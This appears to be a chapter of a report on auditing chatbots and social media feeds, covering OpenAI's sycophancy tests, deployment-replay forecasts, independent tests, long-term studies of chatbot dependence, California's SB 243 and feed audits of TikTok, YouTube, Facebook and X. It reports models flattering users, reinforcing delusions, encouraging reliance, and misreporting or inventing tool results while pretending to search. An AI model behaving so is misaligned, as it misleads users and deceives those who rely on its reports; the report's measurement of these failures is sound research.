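OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to spot checks, sometimes offer an early version to volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

The sycophancy test appeared in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

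These A/B tests measured sycophancy itself instead of users' approval of it, which is an improvement on April. But OpenAI published only the percentage falls, so outsiders do not know how common sycophancy was before or after. It compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o and gave no score for the withdrawn version, so outsiders also cannot check whether the new test would have stopped the April update. OpenAI continued to train one part of the system on approval. GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers a question, learned partly from how often users preferred a response.

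Later tests focused on related harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) includes emotional reliance and signs of delusion or mania in the standard tests before release, and reports A/B tests that counted undesired replies in sensitive conversations. Such replies are so rare that the estimates had wide error bars. For example, if 32 replies in 100,000 encourage unhealthy reliance, a sample of 10,000 will contain about three, and a rise to six could easily be due to chance.

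In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced user simulators, programs that play the user in a long conversation and respond to what the model writes. This is closer to real use because the model's replies shape the later part of the test. OpenAI used simulators again for its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT. None of these four documents lists a sycophancy score among its safety tests. OpenAI never promised to publish the results, so it may still run the test.

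The promise to block launches is the hardest to assess. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, 5.5% of the model's replies failed the company's difficult test for emotional reliance, up from 1.4% for the October version of the previous model. Early measurements on real users also suggested a decline, though with low confidence. OpenAI pointed out that the model still did better than the August version.

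GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models in the August 2026 update, raised a similar question. In conversations with simulated users about self-harm, 9.9% of its replies broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI saw no increase in violations in online experiments with real users, so it released the model and promised to investigate the disparity. It had made the same promise in March and May. OpenAI has not published how large a decline would block a release, so outsiders cannot say whether either launch broke the 2025 commitment.

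OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, but most of its entries concern corrections and additions to the document. An auditor would also want a record of changes to the model.

### Replaying real conversations before release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a new OpenAI test that uses real conversations. They took conversations from users who allowed this use, removed identifying information, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they repeated the measurement on real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

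Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were close and others were far off. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
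| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts beat a no-change baseline in only 11 of the 20 categories. They did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the baseline in 8 of 11 such categories.

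The method samples situations that the old model helped create and scores the new model's reply to each, so it cannot show how users would respond or what the new model would do next. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product.

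Replay would probably have exposed the April update if someone had counted sycophantic replies, because the fault was visible in single replies. But sycophancy is not one of the 20 categories. The closest are the two in the table on emotional reliance and delusional beliefs. For both, the forecast was a slight fall, but the rate rose.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI found that the public data worked least well for technical tasks and software agents, where use has changed most since then.

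### What independent tests found

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT from the outside. Another model, Kimi K2, simulated a user with conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, or pseudoscientific ideas. The researchers ran 14 such scenarios for 20 turns each on GPT-4o and GPT-5, in the ChatGPT app and through the API, the interface that other software uses. Two research assistants graded every reply.

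In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted for severity. This supports OpenAI's report of an improvement, although GPT-5 remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back. Through the API, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as it did in the app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better than in the app. A tester who used only the API, as most do, would have found an improvement roughly twice as large as in the app.

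Timing also affected the results. The two models referred users to outside help about equally often in the app, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4, so a very short test would have measured it at its best. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. The audit is small, and its graders agreed only moderately with one another. It used temporary chats to keep one conversation from influencing the next, so it could not test whether memory makes sycophancy worse.

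Other tests show how much the result depends on the questions. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) challenged GPT-5-nano, a small model, on its answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set, its sycophancy index was 0.53 with minimal reasoning and at most 0.03 with more. On another set, where the model's first answers were usually poor, the index was at its maximum of 1 however much the model reasoned.

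A model may also be right to change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes *unsupported yielding*, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects without offering new information, from *rational updating*, in which it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. A test that counts every change of answer as sycophancy would give its best score to a model that never changes its answer, even when shown evidence that it is wrong, so an auditor needs both rates.

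### Did monitoring work?

OpenAI noticed the fault within three days and had a working earlier version to return to. A yearly audit could not have led to such a quick response. The company published enough detail for others to learn from. Willison, who had found its first explanation "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a computer outage.

But the signals OpenAI watched that weekend included user feedback, and neither account mentions an automatic alarm. In effect, hundreds of millions of people ran the test that the release process lacked. They could because the change was sudden and obvious, and they remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before. If the same flattery had arrived gradually over several updates, fewer people would have had a reason to complain, and some would have enjoyed it.

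GPT-4o's later history supports this. Kirgis and colleagues tested a version released after the rollback, and it still behaved three times as badly as GPT-5 in the app. OpenAI had withdrawn the update that was suddenly worse but kept GPT-4o in service. User complaints reveal sudden changes well. To find a fault that was always present or that grows slowly, a company has to run the same sycophancy test on every version and keep the scores.

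## Chatbots studied over weeks of use

A company can learn how often each version of its chatbot flatters people by running the same sycophancy test on every version. To learn whether the flattery changed anyone's decisions, friendships or mood, researchers have to measure these outcomes in the people themselves and separate the chatbot's influence from everything else that happens to them over a month or a year.

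Most evaluations do not study chatbots over weeks of use, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue. Testers usually grade single replies, so they miss harm that accumulates or appears late. They also write one set of prompts for everybody, although models respond differently to different people. In research that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, models responded more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English. Testers also measure the model's text rather than its effect on the reader.

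### Scenario, impact and participation

Ibrahim and colleagues propose three design principles for *interactive evaluations*, which follow a conversation over many turns, measure its effect on users over time, or do both.

The *scenario* should reflect why and how people use the system. When someone asks for help with a hiring decision, they have a task to finish, and the person at risk may be the job applicant. A test built for that situation is of little use for a companion that someone chats with every evening, because that user has no task and is the one at risk.

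For the *impact measure*, the evaluator writes out how a property of the model affects its behaviour and how that behaviour changes the user, then measures the change in the user. The evaluator can use a questionnaire, such as an established scale for regret about a decision, or record what the user does, such as following the chatbot's advice or disclosing private information when it asks.

The *form of participation* is whether a study uses experiments on people, records of real conversations, or simulated users. Experiments can isolate causes but are expensive and somewhat artificial. Records show natural use and can be numerous enough to capture rare events, but companies hold most of these records. Simulations are cheap and put nobody at risk, but they are useful only if the simulated users behave enough like real ones.

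### A four-week trial with 981 people

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign each participant a version of a product. The groups differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference too large to be chance is evidence that the version caused it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the best-known trial of this kind, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*.

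Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The chatbot communicated by text, in a voice with a neutral manner, or in a voice with a more engaging one. Participants received daily prompts on personal subjects, daily prompts on practical subjects such as budgeting, or no prompts. The combinations made nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

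Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The first result rules out large effects better than small ones. With about 327 participants in each mode, a comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another). It would usually miss a difference half as large.

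*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier analysis of the same trial that was more favourable to voice. Among people with equal usage time, voice users reported less loneliness and less dependence than text users. I would be wary of that comparison in any audit, because the mode can affect how long people talk.

Among the heaviest tenth of users, the largest group had the engaging voice and no prompts. If an engaging voice leads people to talk for longer, and talking for longer harms them, a comparison at equal usage time leaves out that harm.

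The trial had other weaknesses. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed it, and they may differ from those who left. Researchers first measured dependence at the end of week one, so the baseline included any dependence that formed in the first few days. On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less after four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused these changes.

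### Logs joined to surveys

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT use. They built 25 classifiers, which are prompts for a language model to check whether a conversation contains, for example, a pet name or a request for emotional support. They ran these on more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. They kept only each conversation's labels, linked to an internal user number so they could follow the same person for up to three months.

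The study compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among that mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Across both groups, 4,076 people answered an optional 11-question survey.

A small minority of users had most of the emotional conversations. Among about 6,000 power users, most rarely or never triggered a given classifier, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations, a pattern that an average over all users would hide. For most of the power users with at least 14 days of activity, the share of emotional conversations stayed level or fell over time, but for some it rose. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in those people's lives caused the rise.

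The comparison of logs with survey answers covered only about 400 people, far fewer than the headline numbers, because it required both a survey response and enough conversations in English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the labels capture something real. But the respondents were volunteers who had clicked on a pop-up, and the survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones.

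In ordinary use, most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which assigned voice at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear sign that voice makes people emotional. The likely explanation for the difference in ordinary use is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. An auditor with only the logs might have mistaken this for an effect of voice.

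### Why heavy use and loneliness are hard to disentangle

The same problem arises when comparing people by how much they use a chatbot. Suppose that the chatbot has no effect on anyone, and that 200 people in a group of 1,000 have few social ties. Half of those 200 become heavy users, compared with one in eight of the rest. By the end of the year, 60% of the people with few ties and 20% of the others are lonely.

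| | Few social ties | More social ties | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who are lonely | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Light users who are lonely | 60 of 100 | 140 of 700 | 200 of 800 (25%) |

Heavy users are much lonelier overall, but use makes no difference to loneliness among people who started with similar social ties. Researchers who recorded those ties at the start could make this comparison. They could not do the same for something they never recorded, such as a break-up in week two that left someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

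In the four-week trial, people who started with less social contact used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more saw their social contact fall more (−0.217, so usage time accounts for about 5% of the variation in the change). Even so, those who started with the least contact tended to gain a little. Phang and colleagues suggest that this is *regression to the mean*. Someone who fills in a questionnaire during an unusually isolated week will probably score higher next time, whatever they do in between.

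Researchers can isolate the effect of chatbot use by assigning it at random. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot every day for 21 days or to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and four weeks after the study the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

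This trial included the comparison without a chatbot that the larger trial lacked, but it was small. With two equal groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.41 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, a trial would need more than 3,000 people.

Another approach is to vary the chatbot's behaviour by degrees. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial with 20 daily sessions. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, and set the strength of the adjustment with a multiplier. Because they assigned the strength at random, they could draw a dose-response curve, as in a drug trial, and estimate how people's preferences changed from session to session. An operator could use such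 a curve, but not a simple comparison of heavy and light users, to decide how warm a chatbot should be.

### Following people for a year

No trial covered here lasted longer than four weeks. The evidence on slower effects comes from repeated surveys of the same people, who choose how much to use a chatbot.

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are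 Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says that loneliness and chatbot use may influence each other. The broader measure supports an influence in only one direction, so an auditor who chose the questionnaire after seeing the data could report either result.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. How intensively people used the service at the first survey was not directly linked to their well-being at the second. Those who were using it intensively at the second survey had lower well-being, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to time spent with other people in person.

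The estimated effect on well-being is small. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations, too little for most people to notice, though a few could be badly affected.

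The direction of causation is also uncertain because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time. People may have turned to Character.AI because they were already seeing less of their friends. In addition, 63% of the original participants did not return, so the study understates the harm if those who fared worst were the least likely to answer, or overstates it if contented people lost interest.

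### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Detecting rare harms takes far larger samples than any survey can reach. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. It looked for *disempowerment potential*, the paper's term for a risk that the conversation would give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on the user's own values.

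Their method lets the researchers study conversations without reading them. A small model first discards irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rates the rest from "none" to "severe" and briefly describes what happened in each. Software then groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group, without quoting anyone, for the researchers to read.

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those on software development. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a lower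 bound, since someone who later regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

Small classification errors matter a lot when events are this rare. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". If the true rate of severe cases were 0.076% and the model caught all of them, but also wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 40% of the severe cases it reported would be false alarms.

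In the descriptions, problems involving false beliefs usually grew during the conversation, as the user sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built further on the answer. When users asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages, the problem mostly stayed at the same level throughout. A test of single replies would therefore be most misleading about false beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common, especially after May 2025, although a change in who chose to leave ratings could explain this. These conversations got more thumbs-up ratings than average. OpenAI had used the same kind of ratings to train the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

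Because of privacy restrictions, the study treats each conversation separately. It can show escalation within a conversation, but it would miss a person who returns every night for two months and trusts their own judgement a little less each time. OpenAI's study shows that a company can follow people over time without reading what they write, by attaching labels to user ID numbers. The resulting list of users who seem lonely or dependent is itself sensitive, and an operator would have to protect it.

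### Simulated users, and how to check them

Simulating the user avoids the privacy problem because no real user is involved. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnthroBench, a test for 14 behaviours that make a chatbot seem human, such as expressing empathy or claiming a childhood. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots. Three other models labelled the replies, and a label counted if at least two agreed.

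For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. This justifies testing more than one turn, but it doesn't show that chatbots become more human-like as they talk. A behaviour with a constant 10% chance of appearing in each reply would make 76% of its first appearances in turns two to five. A reply with human-like behaviour was more likely to be followed by another, which is better evidence of a build-up, though some subjects may invite such behaviour throughout.

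The developers then checked the test with human participants. They prompted one version of Gemini to show many of the behaviours and another to show few, and randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk to one of the versions for 10 to 20 minutes. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the first version scored 4 and the second 3.25. Because the assignment was random, the result supports the causal claim that the behaviours AnthroBench counts make people see a chatbot as more human.

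Simulated users can behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 real participants on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback, and more capable models were not necessarily more realistic. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for human evaluation. Both may be right, because a simulator that rates every chatbot too highly can still rank them in the correct order. Its ratings would still be a poor guide to whether a particular chatbot is good enough to release.

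Ibrahim and colleagues reply that researchers need not repeat the human experiment every time. Once an experiment has linked a behaviour to an effect on people, an inexpensive test for the behaviour can serve as a proxy for the effect. This reasoning is sound for the effect the experiment measured. AnthroBench's check linked chatbot behaviour to people seeing the chatbot as human after one short conversation, but dependence after a month is a different effect. In the four-week trial, the engaging voice showed more emotional behaviour than the neutral one, yet dependence did not differ significantly between groups. There is therefore no good evidence yet that lowering a chatbot's AnthroBench score would make its users less dependent.

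A proxy can also go out of date as models and habits change, so an operator would need to repeat the human check periodically. Simulators are most attractive for studying people whom it would be wrong to expose to harm, such as teenagers or people in a mental health crisis. But these groups are also the hardest to confirm a realistic simulation of, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which simulations misrepresented marginalised groups.

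### What California requires companion chatbots to report

Lawsuits over harm to vulnerable users, an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission and a Senate hearing have drawn attention to companion chatbots. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires their operators to publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and to give users they know are minors a reminder every three hours to take a break.

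From July 2027, the law also requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and to describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The report may contain only this information, and the office will publish data from it.

The referral count will be hard to interpret. If referrals double from 10,000 to 20,000, the service may have twice as many users, a better detector, or users in greater distress. Dividing by hours of use would not distinguish a better detector from greater distress. Published protocols are more useful, because an outsider can compare them from year to year and test whether the chatbot follows them.

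Gradual harm would mostly not appear in the report. The law does not require the operator to report how use is distributed among users, how heavy users' habits change, or how people fare after six months. Someone who slowly gives up seeing friends in favour of a chatbot, but never mentions suicide, would not add to any figure the operator must disclose.

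## Social media feeds tested with simulated accounts and with real users

The yearly reports California requires will contain only what companion chatbot operators count and send. Outsiders who study social media feeds can gather their own evidence in two ways. They can run *simulated accounts*, which a script operates according to a known pattern of use, and record what the platform shows, or they can recruit real users, change the feeds of some, and survey all of them afterwards.

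Simulated accounts can show how a feed responds to a particular viewing history, but they have no opinions or moods, so they can't show how the feed changes those of real users.

### How to run matched accounts

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a TikTok user who lingers over cooking videos will get more of them. The auditor opens two new accounts with the same language, location and type of browser, and runs them at the same time because the pool of popular videos changes from day to day. A script scrolls through the recommended videos on both accounts. On the *control* account, it plays every video once. On the other, it plays cooking videos twice and all other videos once. If only the second feed fills up with cooking videos, the extra viewing is the likely cause.

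The script that runs a simulated account can be far simpler than the language models that play a chatbot's user, since it only has to decide how long to watch and when to press a button. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues used scripted accounts in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). Each account was meant to watch 250 videos in each of four sessions, with about a day between sessions so that TikTok's system could respond. The researchers varied one factor at a time, such as the country, the watch time, or which videos the account liked.

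Two accounts that behave identically still see different videos, so an auditor has to measure this noise before looking for anything else. Mosnar and colleagues compared videos by the *Jaccard similarity* of their hashtags, which is the number of hashtags two videos share divided by the number of distinct hashtags they have between them. A video tagged "cat", "cute" and "pets" and another tagged "cutecat", "pets" and "fun" share one of five distinct hashtags, so their similarity is 20%. The average similarity between the feeds of two identical accounts was only 10%.

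Depending on the measure, an auditor could use the same recordings to argue that feeds from different countries had almost nothing in common or that they were mostly alike. On the strict measure, feeds from different countries were mostly about a tenth as similar as American feeds were to each other. A more lenient measure in the same study counts two videos as 100% similar if any tag matches or contains another. On that measure, feeds from different countries were about 65% similar, and American feeds were 80–90% similar.

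Control accounts matter just as much. Earlier researchers had observed that as a feed becomes more personal, its videos become less popular on average, because the system turns to niche material. Mosnar and colleagues found that average views fell by 70% between the first and last 125 videos for accounts that watched videos on their chosen topics for longer. Average views also fell by 64% for the matching control accounts, which had no chosen topics, so without these controls an auditor would have attributed the whole 70% drop to personalisation.

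### Separating the viewer's choices from YouTube's recommendations

A script that always plays the top recommendation may end up with a partisan selection of videos. This doesn't show that the recommender made anyone's viewing more partisan, because a real viewer with the same history might have picked even more partisan videos without it.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, directly compared simulated accounts with real users. They took 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. They chose 93 that were heavy in far-right channels, because such histories made up about 1% of the total and a random sample would have contained too few.

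For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. The control bot then watched the other 60 videos in the person's record. The second bot always played the top suggestion in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave each video the partisanship score of its channel and calculated

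viewer's preference = score of the control bot's videos − score of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive result means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied.

The average gap was positive for all three rules. It was small for people who watched centrist news and grew with the amount of far-right material in the viewing history. When the first 60 videos included 30 more far-right ones, the gap was wider by roughly one standard deviation of the partisanship score. It stayed about the same over the next 60 videos, but would have narrowed if the recommendations had led step by step to more extreme channels.

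In a second experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. Far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 made no difference to the sidebar but slowed the change on the homepage. An auditor who recorded only the sidebar would have concluded that YouTube quickly stops recommending a kind of video once a user stops watching it.

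The "preference" in the formula may partly result from past recommendations, because the control bot copies someone who may have used YouTube for years. The method measures what the recommender would do next for a person whose tastes are already settled. It provides good evidence against the claim that YouTube was pushing partisan viewers further right in early 2023, but much weaker evidence about how they became partisan.

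The bots also went through several months of viewing in two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that this altered the recommendations much but could not rule it out. They also could not test the system that had prompted the original alarm, because YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and nobody outside the company can run the old one.

### Repeating the TikTok audits

Mosnar and colleagues repeated two audits of TikTok, one published by Boeker and Urman in 2022 and one by Vombatkere and colleagues in 2024, to see how long an audit's findings last. They ran their accounts in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the first audit. Repeating the audits took five months and about nine person-months of work.

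Much of that time was spent dealing with gaps in the earlier publications. The code for one audit lacked essential parts, and the link to the other audit's code was broken. The papers left out details such as how long an account watched each video. One audit had trained its accounts on a sports event that was long over. In some cases, the accounts had spent less time watching the videos they were supposed to like than watching the others, which would have given TikTok the opposite of the intended signal.

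TikTok itself caused the other problems. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, so the script needed new rules for skipping them. TikTok also changed the code of its web pages several times during the study, and each change could break the script. It banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it. In Italy the bans came so fast that the team stopped the audit there. Mosnar and colleagues suspect that their proxy servers led to the bans, as some were not in the countries the provider claimed.

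| Question | Earlier audits | Repeat in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which action influences the feed most? | Following a creator | Watching a video for longer |
| Does watching beyond 75% of a video matter? | Hardly | Yes, especially at 400% (four full plays) |
| How similar are the feeds of identical accounts? | 35% | 10% |
| How many videos match the account's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% |

Only the last finding clearly held up. The others may have changed because TikTok altered its algorithm, because users now post different videos, or because Mosnar and colleagues corrected the method. Nobody can tell how much each contributed, because the earlier teams did not release lists of the videos their accounts saw.

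The new findings are also open to question, because TikTok's recommender may never have received the likes and follows from most of the simulated accounts. The team requested TikTok's records of these accounts under European data protection law, which lets people request the records a company holds about them. The watch histories matched almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website. The audit had reported that liking videos on a topic first reduced their share of the feed and later increased it. If TikTok did not register the likes, something else caused that pattern.

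The evidence that watching is the strongest signal is also thin. When accounts watched some videos for longer, the similarity between their feeds and the control feeds fell by only 1 to 2% from the first 125 videos to the last. Mosnar and colleagues ran most of their scenarios once. The few they repeated gave much the same results, which makes it less likely that the findings are due to chance but does not resolve the problem of the missing likes.

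An auditor can easily avoid several of these failures by publishing the code and the recommended videos, choosing topics that will still exist in three years, and requesting the platform's records before interpreting the results. Testing likes and follows properly would require the mobile app, which is much harder to automate. The bans are also harder to avoid. Mosnar and colleagues argue that the EU's Digital Services Act permits research accounts that break a platform's terms when the research concerns a systemic risk, but an automatic filter can still close those accounts.

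### Turning off ranking on Facebook and Instagram

The largest project to test feeds on real users was a partnership between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users either to keep the usual ranked feed or to see posts in reverse chronological order. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December.

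People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, and exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed.

After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. A companion experiment kept the ranked feed but cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, and this also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

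The project's academic leaders, Stroud and Tucker, offered several explanations in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023). Three months may be too short, the platforms had already existed for many years, and people also get political information elsewhere. Iyer adds that people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Those services also rank their feeds, so the experiment partly compared one company's algorithm with another's.

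Meta's involvement gave the researchers access that no outsider could have had. Michael Wagner, the academic the project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

### The control group's feed changed during the study

Guess and colleagues' control group had Facebook's normal feed, but Meta changed that feed partway through the study. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election, which Guess and colleagues did not report. Some of these changes were intended to make untrustworthy news less visible.

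Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Some of that difference may have come from the temporary measures rather than Facebook's usual ranking.

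A rough calculation gives an idea of how much. Set the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed at 100, so that the ranked feed averaged 59.1. The emergency period covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the usual level was x and the level during those 51 days was 0.76x, then

(40x + 51 × 0.76x) / 91 = 59.1

which gives x ≈ 68. Facebook's usual ranking would then have reduced untrustworthy content by about 32% instead of 41%. The two studies define "untrustworthy" differently, and misinformation may itself have surged and receded around the election, so the figure is only indicative. Still, on these assumptions the emergency measures account for part of the finding and leave most of it standing.

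Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caveat covers other platforms and other years, but readers could not learn from it that the system changed during the experiment, which is the main complaint. The criticism is weaker against the finding on attitudes, because the emergency measures would need to have hidden a real effect of the usual feed. That is possible, but Bagchi and colleagues do not test it.

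Bagchi and colleagues note that the researchers had registered their plans in advance, while platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. The public still does not know the timing and effect of most of the 63 changes. A dated changelog, like the one in a Reward Report, would have let the researchers analyse the weeks before and after 3 November separately.

Facebook has changed its feed again since then. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that algorithm changes made news less visible in those years. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates the effects of later ranking updates, including one in 2021 that explicitly reduced the visibility of political and civic news. It reports an immediate, large and lasting effect on the share of political posts in the feed, while their total volume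 barely changed. The 2020 experiment remains the best evidence about that year's feed, which is no longer in use.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most people in the Meta experiment had presumably used a ranked feed for years before the researchers removed it. If the feed had already changed their views, three months without it might not change them back. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off cannot distinguish a lasting effect from no effect.

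Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching in both directions between X's ranked and chronological feeds. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the two, so the researchers did not need the company's help. They recruited active American users, 24% of whom had been using the chronological feed, and paid each to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people.

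The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
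| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off were. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

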